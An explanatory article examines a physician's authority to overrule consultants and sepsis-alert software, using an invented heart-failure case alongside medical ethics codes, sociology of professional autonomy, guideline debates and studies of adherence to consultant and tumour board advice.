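# The doctor's authority to overrule colleagues and AI systems

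## What it means for a doctor to overrule advice

Doctors usually have advice from colleagues and, increasingly, from software when they make a decision. By professional custom, the treating physician, who is responsible for the patient's care, decides what to do with this advice. The authority to make the clinical decision after hearing everyone is called the final say. To overrule advice is to consider it and decide against it. Hospitals usually call this an "override" when the advice comes from a computer, and the Right to Override Act gives that word a separate legal definition. The final say is limited because the patient can refuse what the doctor decides.

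In an invented case, a 74-year-old man with long-standing heart failure comes to hospital short of breath. His pulse and breathing are fast, and his blood pressure is slightly low but steady. He has no fever. His white cell count is slightly raised, and so is his lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Software in the hospital's record system warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics. The treating physician consults an infectious disease specialist, who agrees with the software. She disagrees with them both because the man stopped taking his water tablets ten days ago and his ankles are swollen, and she thinks his heart failure explains all these findings.

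Cases like his are common enough to take seriously. Lengquist, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis mimics among presumed sepsis patients at intensive care admission*, reviewed the records of 2,664 patients who met the criteria for presumed sepsis at four Swedish intensive care units. They found no probable infection in 25% of them, and acute heart failure was among the most common reasons those patients needed intensive care. The share without infection ranged from 14% to 29% depending on how strictly the researchers defined infection. Most patients with presumed sepsis did have it, so a doctor who suspects heart failure instead is, before weighing other evidence, more likely to be wrong than right, at least among patients this ill. No quick test settles the matter either. C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation, separated the two groups only modestly. *Mortality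 and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* describes judgments about the probability of sepsis as inherently subjective and accepts that physicians may disagree in many cases.

Either mistake can hurt the patient. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites a rise in mortality of about 8% for every hour that sepsis treatment is delayed. By contrast, Lengquist and colleagues describe a case compiled from several patients' records, in which doctors treated a 78-year-old woman for abdominal sepsis with antibiotics, fluids and a ventilator. An ultrasound scan then showed that both sides of her heart were failing, and she died in intensive care.

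### Who advises, who orders and who consents

The software and the consultant both advise the doctor. The American Medical Association (AMA) distinguishes in its code of ethics between consulting another physician "for advice" and referring a patient to another professional "to provide care". The doctor hands over care only in a referral. A legal guide from Louisiana State University's law school gives the example of a doctor who values a cardiologist's skill with heart tests but thinks the cardiologist recommends bypass surgery too readily. The doctor should make clear that this is a consultation and tell the patient beforehand why the two may recommend different things. A cardiologist who believes the doctor is endangering the patient by playing down the condition must tell the patient, preferably with the doctor's cooperation. So in the sepsis case, the consultant may speak up about the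 antibiotics but does not have the final say.

Hospitals use software to restrict who can order treatment. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, studied a sepsis system called TREWS at a 285-bed American hospital. Nurses and doctors could all see every part of its page, but only "providers", the American term for clinicians licensed to order treatment, could place orders there. The 13 physicians and seven nurses interviewed did not feel that the system had taken anything from them. The physicians believed that they kept ultimate responsibility, and said that they would follow their own judgment when they disagreed with the system. These are the views of 20 people at one hospital where the system was popular, and what they believed about their decisions may differ from what influenced them.

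The antibiotics also need the patient's agreement. Under the AMA's *Patient Rights* (2022), a patient who has the capacity to decide may accept or refuse any recommended intervention, and may get a second opinion. If he lacks that capacity, the AMA's *Informed Consent* (2022) directs physicians to his surrogate, the person who decides on his behalf. The treating physician therefore has the final say only among the professionals. If the physician agreed with the software and the consultant that the man should have antibiotics, but he understood the danger and refused, he would not get them.

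A patient may refuse treatment but cannot make a physician prescribe it. Under the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Physician and Patient Relationships, Professional Responsibility* (2019), nobody may compel physicians to prescribe a treatment that violates their good judgment. The two freedoms also rest on different grounds. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, point out that a patient may decide against all rational reasons, "to the point of arbitrariness", because it is his life. A physician may not, because her freedom to decide exists to help her serve the patient's health and wishes. On their account, that freedom may shrink wherever something else serves those ends better.

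### Rules, predictions and language

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient to help someone decide on care. These systems work in different ways. A rule-based alert goes off when measurements cross fixed thresholds. Before TREWS, the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied had an alert that went off whenever a patient met two standard criteria for body-wide inflammation and one for a failing organ. A doctor can check a rule like that by eye and see that a bad heart might set it off. A predictive model such as TREWS offers no such rule to check. TREWS learned from five years of records at three hospitals which combinations of history and measurements go with sepsis, and it uses these patterns to calculate a risk score. Its page marks the most influential measurements with a star, but the doctor cannot redo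 the calculation. A language model works on text. The system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* uses one only when a predictive model's score falls close to the cut-off. The language model then reads the clinical notes and assesses how likely sepsis and its mimics are. In the invented case, it might pick up a line about the water tablets that a model given only pulse rates and blood results would not receive. A language model can also give its reasons in sentences, which a doctor can compare with the chart, though a sensible reason does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

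These differences affect what a doctor needs to disagree. She needs another explanation for the readings that triggered a rule-based alert, whereas to disagree with a predictive model she needs some idea of its record and of what information it can't take in. An emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and studies of rule-based alerts at other hospitals found sepsis in fewer than 20% of the patients flagged. Designers accept many false alarms in order to miss few cases, so they expect doctors to decide against sepsis alerts as an ordinary part of using them.

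Agreement between advisers can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, identified 87% of high-risk patients. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. If the software in the invented case works the same way, and the consultant read its warning before examining the man, the two opinions given to the treating physician are not fully independent.

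### Ignoring, refusing, objecting and delaying

On the TREWS page, the provider could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information came in. A provider who dismisses an alert after weighing it has overruled it, while one who leaves it unanswered has ignored it without making a decision. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, leaving roughly 3,500 with no recorded answer. By contrast, staff at one large health system using the Epic model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. Fatigue and workload account for much of the missing responses, so the other 87% should not be counted as disagreement.

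A doctor who clicks "dismiss" on an alert may not be overruling it. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five resident doctors and five nurses who used the Epic system in Chicago. They dismissed some alerts because the alerts conflicted with their own assessment. They dismissed others because the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, the alert interrupted urgent work, or they were not on the team in charge. Only the first reason makes a dismissal an overruling, so a hospital that counts every dismissal as a disagreement will overestimate how often its doctors disagree with the software.

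Overruling advice also differs from refusing an order, which comes from someone with the authority to give it. The treating physician can decide against the consultant without disobeying an order because the consultant has only offered an opinion. If she ordered antibiotics and a nurse declined to give them, the nurse would be refusing an order and would have to answer for it. Hospital policy can make this distinction less clear. If a rule required antibiotics after every sepsis alert, the software's advice would be close to an order, and a physician who withheld them would be going against her employer as well as a colleague.

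Conscientious objection means declining to take part in a treatment because it violates one's deeply held beliefs; abortion and euthanasia are the usual examples. The AAFP policy protects "good judgment" and "personally held moral principles" in the same sentence, but they are different grounds for refusal. Under the AMA's *Physician Exercise of Conscience*, an objecting doctor should say in advance which services she will not provide, tell the patient about all relevant options, and in general refer him to someone who will treat him. Conscientious objection doesn't fit the sepsis case, where the physician objects to antibiotics on medical rather than moral grounds. She believes that the man has no infection, which tests may prove wrong, and it would make little sense to send him to a colleague for drugs that she thinks he does not need.

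Often the physician does not have to choose at once. For an adult with possible sepsis but without shock (circulatory collapse), the Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest a rapid, time-limited investigation, then antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion if the concern persists. Where infection looks unlikely, they suggest deferring antibiotics and watching the patient closely. For shock, they recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all of this advice as very low. The treating physician can therefore take blood cultures, send the man for a heart scan and promise a decision by ten o'clock. She has not overruled anyone by waiting until then, but if ten o'clock passes and no one reassesses him, she has neglected the advice.

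### May, should and can

Arguments about doctors and software often conflate three questions: whether the doctor is allowed to overrule the advice, whether she should in a particular case, and whether she can in practice.

A doctor's authority to overrule advice is part of professional autonomy, the freedom of a profession and each of its members to decide how their work is done and judged. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, found no agreed definition of a physician's autonomy. Writers use the term for control over earnings and choice of specialty as well as over diagnosis and treatment, but only control over diagnosis and treatment is at stake when a doctor overrules advice. The review covered seven studies of physicians' views on AI, and in three of them participants agreed that physicians should remain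 the final authority in clinical decisions. Funer and Wiesing take a similar position, but hold that a physician has no right to ignore a tool once evidence shows that it leads to better decisions for patients. She does have a right, and sometimes a duty, to depart from its recommendation if she has arguments that it is not the best course for this patient. On this view, the treating physician must look at the sepsis warning but may then decide against it.

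The physician may overrule the advice, but she could still be wrong to do so. Whether she should depends on the patient's condition. His swollen ankles and missed tablets support her decision, while his raised white cells and the possibility that he has both heart failure and an infection weigh against it. Courts judge her decision by the standard of care, the level of care that a reasonably competent practitioner would give. Researchers tend to look at whether the advice turned out to be right. They call following wrong advice over-reliance, or automation bias if the adviser is a machine, and rejecting right advice under-reliance. If the man's blood cultures grow bacteria the next day, the physician under-relied on both her advisers, though she may still have met the standard of care given what she knew that evening. Reliance here means acting on advice, whatever one says about it. Trust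 is the belief that the advice can be depended on, and a doctor may trust a system in general and still reject a particular recommendation.

A doctor has effective authority to overrule advice when she has the time, information, skill and protection to use the final say she holds on paper. No ethics code supplies these conditions. Funer and Wiesing group them under information, competence and voluntariness. The physician needs to know enough about the tool to judge its output, to have the skill to weigh that output against guidelines and her own findings and explain the result to the patient, and to be free of pressure to comply. Each condition can fail for mundane, practical reasons. Clinicians interviewed by Owoyemi and colleagues complained that the alert gave no clear reason and that they could not reopen it after closing it, which makes it hard to challenge its advice. Short staffing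 can leave no time for a second look. Funer and Wiesing also report, from fields outside medicine, that a person who disagrees with an AI recommendation often has to produce far more and better evidence than went into it. They warn that without firm legal protection, doctors may come to treat recommendations as "quasi-commands" because they fear the consequences of deviating.

Whether a doctor is allowed to overrule advice, whether she should, and whether she is able to in practice are separate questions. For example, a policy might let the treating physician override any alert if she writes a full justification. Perhaps she should override a sepsis warning, but with thirty other patients, she will probably order the antibiotics instead. A trainee on the same ward can dismiss the warning on his screen, even though the decision belongs to his supervisor.

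## Professional autonomy and where it comes from

The treating physician in the sepsis case can overrule two advisers partly because governments gave doctors unusual control over their own work. For much of the twentieth century, doctors answered mainly to other doctors for the quality of their work, whereas most workers answer to employers, customers or outside inspectors. People still disagree about whether patients benefited from this arrangement, and the arguments on both sides apply to advice from software as well as from colleagues.

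### How doctors gained control

Professional control began with licensing. *Managing Professional Work* explains that successful professional associations obtain the state's backing for a monopoly, in which the state licenses physicians to practise medicine and forbids everyone else from practising it. In *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article of the late 1960s, the American sociologist Eliot Freidson traced much of the profession's strength to this monopoly. Without a licence, a person could hardly admit a patient to hospital, prescribe drugs or order laboratory tests, however much they knew.

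Fredric Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, dates the American bargain to about 1910, when Abraham Flexner published a report on the gap between what medical science knew and what doctors did with it. Organised medicine, led by the American Medical Association, promised to close the gap and received broad, monopoly-like powers in return. Following Freidson, Wolinsky divides the process into two stages. An occupation can complete the first alone, by setting educational requirements, writing a code of ethics and showing that its work is valuable. For the second, it needs the state to grant it autonomy, which the state does only if the public believes, rightly or wrongly, that the profession serves others. Once the profession has its autonomy, nobody else can regulate it, so it has to regulate itself.

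In Britain the state helped doctors escape lay employers. Friendly societies, or mutual insurance clubs, had hired doctors to treat their members. Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner, recounts in *A New Kind of Doctor* (1988) how David Lloyd George's national insurance scheme took over these "club practices". Local doctors and government appointees soon dominated the committees that ran the scheme, and the societies lost what local democratic control they had. The British Medical Association still forecast the end of "clinical freedom", a doctor's freedom to choose treatment, in 1912 and in 1948, when the National Health Service began. As late as 1976, the health minister David Owen declined to issue doctors with any guidelines on clinical freedom, which he called "precious to both sides of the House" (Hansard, 1976).

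American doctors also resisted commercial employers. Many states adopted the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, which bars companies that doctors do not own from practising medicine, and often from employing doctors to do so. The worry is that a company owes loyalty to its owners and might press its doctors to put profit before patients. However, the exceptions are broad and commonly cover hospitals. Most American physicians now work for hospitals or other corporate health systems, according to Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025). Doctors who owned their practices could decide for themselves whether to adopt a new technology, while employed doctors have had to use the electronic systems their employers installed.

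### Freidson on the content and terms of work

The most influential analysis of doctors' professional autonomy is Freidson's *Profession of Medicine* (1970). He defined a profession as an occupation that has gained a dominant position among related occupations, and with it control over the substance of its own work. Formal institutions protect doctors from outside supervision, whereas cab drivers work largely unsupervised only because nobody has much interest in supervising them. Doctors also direct and evaluate nurses and technicians, who have no such authority over doctors.

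Freidson distinguished control over the content of work from control over its terms, such as pay and organisation. His encyclopedia article compared three countries. American medical associations largely decided how political and legal power applied to medicine, British ones negotiated with the state, and Soviet doctors had no independent body to negotiate for them. The terms of work therefore varied a great deal, but in all three countries doctors decided what counted as scientifically acceptable practice. The distinction explains how the treating physician can be a salaried employee on a rota she did not choose and still have the final say over antibiotics.

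Freidson complained that doctors had won freedom from outside regulation and then did little to regulate each other. In a large group practice he studied with Buford Rhea, doctors could see parts of each other's work but mostly kept their complaints to themselves. The group had no sanction between a reprimand and expulsion. More generally, American doctors who disapproved of a colleague stopped working with him. This "boycott" pushed him towards others with standards like his own, out of sight of the people who might have corrected him.

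Freidson reports that Mary Goss found similar restraint in a clinic with a formal hierarchy. Senior physicians there reviewed case records and had the right to give orders, but very rarely did so and offered advice instead. A junior doctor had to consider the advice but could reject it if he could justify his decision from medical knowledge and his own experience and took responsibility for the outcome. Junior doctors therefore had nearly the final say, even against their superiors.

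In passages that Wolinsky quotes from the 1970 book, Freidson argued that autonomy had given medicine "a self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability of its knowledge". He blamed the profession's structure, not its members' character. He accepted doctors' autonomy over technical matters but thought that lay people should have as much say as experts on moral questions. His evidence was thin, as he admitted, and came mostly from a few American studies of the early 1960s. It is better support for the claim that doctors seldom corrected each other than for any estimate of how much harm resulted.

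Later sociologists argued that the profession was losing its power. Marie Haug pointed to better-educated patients, growing specialisation and computers that made medical knowledge available to anyone. John McKinlay argued that corporate employment was turning doctors into ordinary workers. Freidson replied in the mid-1980s that individual doctors might now take orders, but from other doctors, so the profession kept its autonomy even where its members lost some of theirs. He also said that each profession decides what knowledge to store in computers and knows how to interpret their output. That reply fits a rule-based alert better than a model like TREWS, because no doctor chose the patterns the model uses.

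### What the World Medical Association claims

Doctors' organisations present the same autonomy as a protection for patients. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the *Declaration of Madrid on Professional Autonomy and Self-Regulation* in 1987 and later replaced it with two documents, one on the individual doctor and one on regulation.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008, amended 2018) claims that doctors should be free to use their professional judgment in treating patients "without undue or inappropriate influence by outside parties or individuals". It argues that medicine is highly complex, that long training makes doctors expert at weighing evidence, and that patients expect recommendations free of outside pressure. It warns that unreasonable restraints from governments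 and administrators may lack evidence and damage trust. It also says that no member of the care team should interfere with the independence of the physician who "assumes the ultimate responsibility" for the patient.

The association accepts that professional rules, standards and the evidence base limit doctors' autonomy, that doctors must take account of available resources, and that peer review may impose reasonable restrictions. It also says that colleagues with concerns about a treatment should be able to voice them without fear of reprisal. However, it does not define "undue" influence, so a hospital and a doctor could disagree about whether a rule requiring antibiotics after every alert is a professional standard or undue influence.

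The other document, the *Declaration of Madrid on Professionally-led Regulation* (2009), originally opened with the claim that regulation led by the profession would "enhance and assure" each doctor's right to treat patients without interference. The World Medical Association's 2019 revision opened instead with the best interests of citizens and public confidence. Both versions keep doctors at the centre of regulating doctors, and the association has to ask for trust on this because it represents the doctors who would hold the power. Its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) extends the position to software. AI should strengthen human judgment without replacing it, though it may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently if humans remain accountable.

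### The argument for the final say

These documents and the writings of medical ethicists contain an argument that the treating physician should decide, rather than her advisers. It has four premises: she knows this patient, she owes this patient her loyalty, general medical knowledge leaves room for doubt about this case, and she will answer personally for the result.

The premise about knowledge rests on what the physician can see and advisers cannot. The physician has examined the man's ankles, heard about the water tablets and perhaps learned what he fears most. Funer and Wiesing argue that no general rule can fully provide for a patient's particular circumstances and wishes, so departing from rules is sometimes a duty. But if doctors varied their treatment mainly to suit individual patients, the differences should mostly average out across whole districts, and they do not. John Wennberg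 and Alan Gittelsohn, in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (1973), compared districts of Vermont and found that surgeons in some of them performed common operations, such as removing tonsils, far more often than surgeons in others. Differences in illness did not readily explain the gaps. They may arise because, as Freidson had already suggested, doctors who work in separate circles, each with its own standards, have little chance to notice that others practise differently. The variation suggests that a patient's treatment often depends on which doctor they see, when it should depend on the patient, though it does not establish which rate is right or that any one decision was wrong.

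Doctors, like administrators, insurers and software companies, can have interests that differ from the patient's, even though loyalty to the patient is supposed to set them apart. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend operating, and an employed doctor has a reason to please her employer. The World Medical Association (2009) warns that unacknowledged conflicts of interest can seriously undermine trust, and asks doctors to disclose even potential ones, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. A loyal doctor can also be mistaken, so her loyalty is a much better reason to trust her motives than to trust her diagnosis.

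Doctors have room to use judgment because the evidence does not settle every case. Freidson doubted that medicine was as uncertain as doctors claimed. He argued that much everyday practice was routine and that medicine had a more precise scientific basis than many other technical occupations. In his view, doctors exaggerate the uncertainty of their work and insist on personal experience as the final test because they prefer action to doubt and face blame when things go wrong. Research at the University of Kansas medical school found that only someone with more clinical experience could answer an argument based on it. Even real uncertainty does not favour the treating doctor in particular. If blood results leave the diagnosis open for the treating doctor, they also leave it open for the consultant and the software, so she still needs a reason to prefer her own reading.

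Of the premises behind professional autonomy, medical training teaches personal responsibility most directly. The Kansas students often heard in lectures that a mistake could endanger a patient's life, and they learned that the doctor who works directly with the patient takes the blame for bad results. Blaming someone for a decision she could not control seems unfair, so people often defend authority and blame together. But a doctor's willingness to take the blame does not make her decision better for the patient. Freidson thought it could make decisions worse, because a doctor who expects blame becomes defensive about outside evaluation. The premise is also partly circular, since the doctor answers for the decision largely because custom already gives it to her. A hospital could in principle divide the decision and the responsibility differently.

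The argument still supports giving the treating physician the final say by default, because someone has to combine the advice with the patient's wishes and act on it. It gives weaker support for rejecting a particular recommendation. To do that, she needs a specific fact, such as the missed tablets, that her advisers did not know or did not weigh properly.

### How evidence and guidelines narrowed the authority

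Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on the best available research, made personal experience a weaker defence of a doctor's decisions. Clinical trials, alone or analysed together, can show that a treatment fails even when many experienced doctors are sure it works. In *The end of clinical freedom* (1983), the British cardiologist John Hampton wrote that clinical freedom had been "a cloak for ignorance" at best and "an excuse for quackery" at worst. He complained that many doctors preferred new and unproved treatments to tested ones with modest benefits.

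Hampton thought clinical freedom had ended by accident, because the cost of tests and treatments was rising and the economy could not pay for them all, rather than because of evidence. He wanted doctors to use the occasion to demand better research, and to give new treatments, such as coronary bypass surgery for patients without symptoms, only within proper trials. He also wanted health services to place expensive new scanners only in institutions able to evaluate them, and to accept a costly new drug only if it proved superior to a cheaper old one. These proposals would have moved many decisions from doctors treating individual patients to the people who design trials and budgets.

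Others thought clinical freedom had survived within limits. Hoffenberg argued in *Clinical freedom* that patients' wishes, ethics, law and scarce resources all properly constrain doctors, but that British doctors still had considerable freedom and used it responsibly. Evidence-based medicine revived the dispute. Parker's *False dichotomies* describes critics who feared that it would reduce patients to averages and deny any need for interpretation and judgment.

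Most doctors encounter this evidence in guidelines, which are written recommendations for treating a given condition. In *The Gold Standard* (2003), the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg treated guidelines as procedural standards, which specify the steps to take in a situation. They argued that such standards do not simply replace judgment, because people have to adapt a standard to local conditions before it works. Doctors also write many guidelines themselves. A guideline can therefore reduce each doctor's freedom while preserving the profession's control over the content of medicine, much as Freidson said of orders from other doctors. The World Medical Association (2013) defended that control when it objected to non-medical bodies in the European Union setting standards for clinical care.

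Before guidelines, a doctor who disagreed could appeal to her experience. Where a good guideline exists, she is expected to know it and to have a reason for departing from it. Most guidelines leave room for such reasons because they address a typical patient, and the trials behind them often exclude people who are very old or have several illnesses. A 74-year-old with heart failure and a possible infection might fit two conflicting guidelines, one that favours giving fluids and another that favours removing them. Many guideline panels also grade their advice, commonly using "recommend" when nearly all patients should have a treatment and "suggest" when the right choice depends more on circumstances.

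The quality of guidelines also varies. Scott and Guyatt, in *Suggestions for improving guideline utility and trustworthiness*, cite a review of 130 guidelines that American subspecialty societies produced between 2006 and 2011. Only a third met more than half of the standards that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had set on matters such as panel membership and conflicts of interest. The figures are old, and a poorly produced guideline may still give sound advice, but they are a good reason for doctors to examine a guideline before following it, though not to ignore guidelines in general. Funer and Wiesing accept the patient's characteristics, preferences and abilities as proper reasons to depart from a guideline, but not flaws in the doctor's own reasoning or financial incentives in the payment system.

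### What autonomy requires when AI gives the advice

Funer and Wiesing apply the same reasoning to AI. They think AI does not affect a physician's freedom of conscience, so their three conditions (information, competence and freedom from pressure) concern only her professional judgment.

Someone must evaluate the system's training data and the evidence that using it benefits patients before any doctor weighs its recommendations. The doctor then needs enough detail to judge how well a recommendation fits her patient. Funer and Wiesing do not require her to understand how the system produced every answer. Evidence-based medicine already lets doctors use treatments that have been shown to work, even when nobody fully understands why. An explanation is still valuable, particularly when the AI contradicts a guideline, because it may reveal that the system was trained on few patients like hers.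 Funer and Wiesing cite Julia Amann and colleagues, who argue that developers deliberately weaken the doctor's ability to catch errors when they could provide an explanation but do not.

Using an AI tool competently takes more than reading a risk score. Funer and Wiesing adopt a list of skills that includes knowing a tool's error rates, understanding how poor input affects its output, remembering which narrow task it was built for, monitoring its results over time, and noticing how using it affects one's own abilities. If a doctor cannot resolve a conflict between the software, a guideline and her own judgment, she may have to tell the patient so and let him choose which to rely on. That respects his wishes but leaves him with a technical problem that his doctor could not solve.

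Freedom from pressure depends on the hospital, whose managers should not require doctors to follow a recommendation for non-medical reasons, such as revenue. Funer and Wiesing object in particular to systems whose designers rely on a doctor to carry out a review that she cannot do. Their account is a conceptual analysis and does not test whether doctors who meet these conditions make better decisions. They also ask how good the training data must be before doctors use a tool for decisions about the length and quality of a patient's life, but they do not set a threshold.

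## How doctors disagree with colleagues

Early rules for disagreements between doctors gave the treating physician less power than she has now. Thomas Percival wrote the best-known set in *Medical Ethics* (1803), and a Philadelphia printing of 1823, *Extracts from Dr. Percival*, made them available to American readers. When several doctors met to discuss a patient, they gave their opinions in order of seniority, starting with the most junior. The majority decided, and the patient's own physician had the deciding vote only if there was a tie. He could, however, change the treatment later if events required it or if he came to understand the illness better.

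The American Medical Association copied much of this into its first code of ethics in 1847. Under the code, the attending physician spoke first, and he could vary the agreed treatment only after an unexpected change in the patient's condition. If two doctors could not agree, they called a third as umpire. If they could not get one, the patient chose which of them to trust. A physician left in the minority had to withdraw politely from the case, even if he was the attending physician.

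The code also required doctors to keep their disagreements private. No doctor could hint, "by words nor manner", that he had not agreed to some part of the treatment, and all had to "equally share the credit of success as well as the blame of failure". Sharing the blame made sense under majority rule, because no single doctor controlled the decision. But because of the secrecy, a patient might not learn that his doctors disagreed unless they deadlocked and asked him to choose between them.

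Modern codes have dropped both the vote and the secrecy. Under the American College of Physicians' *Ethics Manual*, the principal physician keeps responsibility for the patient unless she has formally transferred it, and she may call in another consultant if she disagrees with the first. Percival also thought that a doctor who saw a colleague endangering a patient should speak to the colleague privately first, and tell the patient or family afterwards if necessary. That rule has lasted better, and the consultant's duty to warn the patient, preferably with the treating doctor's cooperation, works in much the same way.

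### What happens when the treating physician says no

No single procedure applies everywhere, but a disagreement usually starts with a conversation. Sometimes it ends there, because the two doctors were answering different questions. *Impact of Inter-Physician Communication on the Effectiveness of Medical Consultations* (Lee, Pappius and Goldman, 1983) found that in 14% of hospital consultations the two doctors completely disagreed about both the reason for the consultation and the main clinical problem. In the sepsis case, the treating physician would ask the infectious disease specialist whether he knew about the missed water tablets. He might ask her how heart failure explains the raised white cells. Either could then change their mind. *Ten Commandments for Effective Consultations* (Goldman, Lee and Rudd, 1983) similarly advises consultants to establish what the question is, see the patient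 themselves and talk to the other doctor directly.

If the two doctors still disagree, the treating physician can ask for a third opinion. A cardiologist with an ultrasound machine would be a good choice here, because a heart scan would add information that neither doctor has. A second infectious disease specialist who has already read the first one's note would add much less. The treating physician can reject the third opinion too, but if she keeps asking until somebody agrees with her, that agreement is only weak evidence that she is right.

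She then decides, explains the disagreement to the patient and writes it down. A useful note records what the consultant advised, why she decided otherwise, what would change her mind and when she will reassess the patient. For the man with heart failure, it might say that she has taken blood cultures, will reassess him at ten o'clock and will start antibiotics if he develops a fever or his blood pressure falls. A note that only criticises the consultant gives the doctor on the next shift nothing to act on, and it may read badly in court.

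If the treating physician rejects the consultant's advice, the consultant can examine the patient again, repeat the advice, or take a serious concern to the head of the department. Some disagreements end in a transfer of care, usually because the patient prefers the consultant's plan or because the treating physician feels unable to continue. The treating physician remains responsible until another doctor accepts the patient and takes over the final say.

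### How often doctors follow a consultant's advice

Much of the research on this question builds on *The Effectiveness of a Consultation* by Sears and Charlson (1983), who found that doctors complied better when consultants made fewer recommendations. Cefalu (1996), describing what appears to be the same study, reports overall compliance of 77% across 202 consultations. The following year, consultants were encouraged to make no more than five recommendations. Their lists got shorter, but compliance stayed at about 72%. The surgeons receiving the advice followed 75% of the recommendations that a surgeon considered essential and only 44% of the others.

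In *Variables Affecting Compliance with General Medical Recommendations*, Coventry (1985) tested the same ideas at an American army hospital, using 1,705 recommendations that internists gave surgeons in 419 consultations. Surgeons followed 96.1% of the recommendations labelled crucial and 89.4% of the rest. They were also more likely to follow advice about treatment (94.1%) than advice about tests (87.4%). In *The effectiveness of cardiology consultation*, Mackenzie, Popkin and colleagues found a wider gap of this kind for cardiologists' advice, with doctors following 82% of drug recommendations and 64% of diagnostic ones.

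Surgeons complete long lists of recommendations less often partly because of simple arithmetic. A surgeon who follows each recommendation 90% of the time will complete a list of one 90% of the time and a list of eight only about 43% of the time, without objecting to any particular item. Coventry found that surgeons were much less likely to complete long lists, but in a direct comparison the length of the list did not significantly affect whether they followed a given recommendation. None of his variables predicted much. A model that combined the patient's age, the severity of illness, the type of consultation and the length of the list classified 61% of consultations correctly, while guessing that the surgeon would follow every recommendation would have been right 73% of the time.

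Doctors also seem more likely to follow clear advice. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes a study in which doctors followed 64% of recommendations that gave neither the dose nor the duration of a treatment, 85% of those that gave one, and all of those that gave both. Only about 30 consultations gave both, so the 100% figure is weak evidence. Other estimates of how often doctors follow recommendations vary widely. *Adherence to recommendations of inpatient geriatric consultation teams* puts the rate at 69.7%, while Were, Abernathy and colleagues (2009) state in *Using Computerized Provider Order Entry and Clinical Decision Support* that doctors implement only half of consultants' recommendations.

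Most of these studies record what doctors did but not why, so a forgotten blood test looks the same as a deliberate refusal. *Primary Care Psychiatry eConsults at a Rural Academic Medical Center* does give reasons. Psychiatrists at the center advised primary care doctors in writing, and the doctors acted on at least one recommendation in 282 of 300 cases. Of the other 18 cases, the patient refused in 14 and got better without treatment in two, and the doctor refused in the remaining two.

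### Departures from cancer case conferences

Cancer specialists often advise as a group at a case conference, or tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others discuss a patient and recommend a treatment. The treating physician then takes the recommendation to the patient, and many hospitals later check whether the patient received the treatment. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, found that between 64% and 96% of recommendations were carried out, and that in the most recent studies the most common reported reason for not following one was the patient's preference.

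Doctors seem to deliberately overrule their colleagues only rarely, though hospitals record it badly. *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival* (Kandemir, Roeper and colleagues, 2025) followed 458 patients with bowel cancer at a German hospital, 88.6% of whom received everything the tumor board recommended. Of the other 52, 23 made that choice themselves, most by refusing chemotherapy. Seven needed different treatment because their condition or diagnosis had changed. The records showed only two cases in which the physician preferred something else with no change in the patient's condition. They gave no reason for the remaining 20, which could include more disagreements.

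Another German study had no category for disagreement. In *Adherence to interdisciplinary tumor board recommendations*, Braulke, Kober and colleagues (2023) traced 949 cases at two centres and found that doctors followed the tumor board's recommendation in 91.9% of them. They counted a recommendation as followed if the recommended kind of treatment began, whatever the drug or dose. They mention that doctors may depart from a recommendation at their own discretion, but they sorted the departures into medical reasons, the patient's wish and unknown reasons. Their figures therefore don't show how often doctors departed from a recommendation because they thought it was wrong.

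Doctors sometimes have grounds to depart from a conference's recommendation. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* cites work by Hollunder and colleagues, in which individual physicians' decisions were among the most common reasons for changing a plan. Those doctors were worried about the patient's other illnesses or about serious side effects. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study in which presenters mentioned other illnesses in only half of cases and non-medical information in fewer than 10%. The treating physician may therefore know facts that the conference did not. However, a hospital that counts departures may discourage her from acting on them. The German Cancer Society expects doctors at certified skin cancer centres to depart from no more than 25% of recommendations, and those at children's cancer centres from fewer than 5%.

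Doctors followed the advice of a national conference in Belgium far less often. *A nationwide comprehensive genomic profiling and molecular tumor board platform* (Volders, Aftimos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference's experts recommended treatments based on genetic tests of advanced tumours, and that doctors followed the advice for 104 of 454 patients, or 23%. The most common reason for not following it was the treating physician's choice, at 27%. But most of the advice was to join a clinical trial, and often there was no trial within reach or the patient was deteriorating too fast. Trials are hard to arrange elsewhere too. In *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma*, doctors followed most advice about tests and treatment, but only about a third of the recommendations to enrol patients in trials. The Belgian figure is probably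 low more because of the kind of advice given than because Belgian oncologists are unusually independent.
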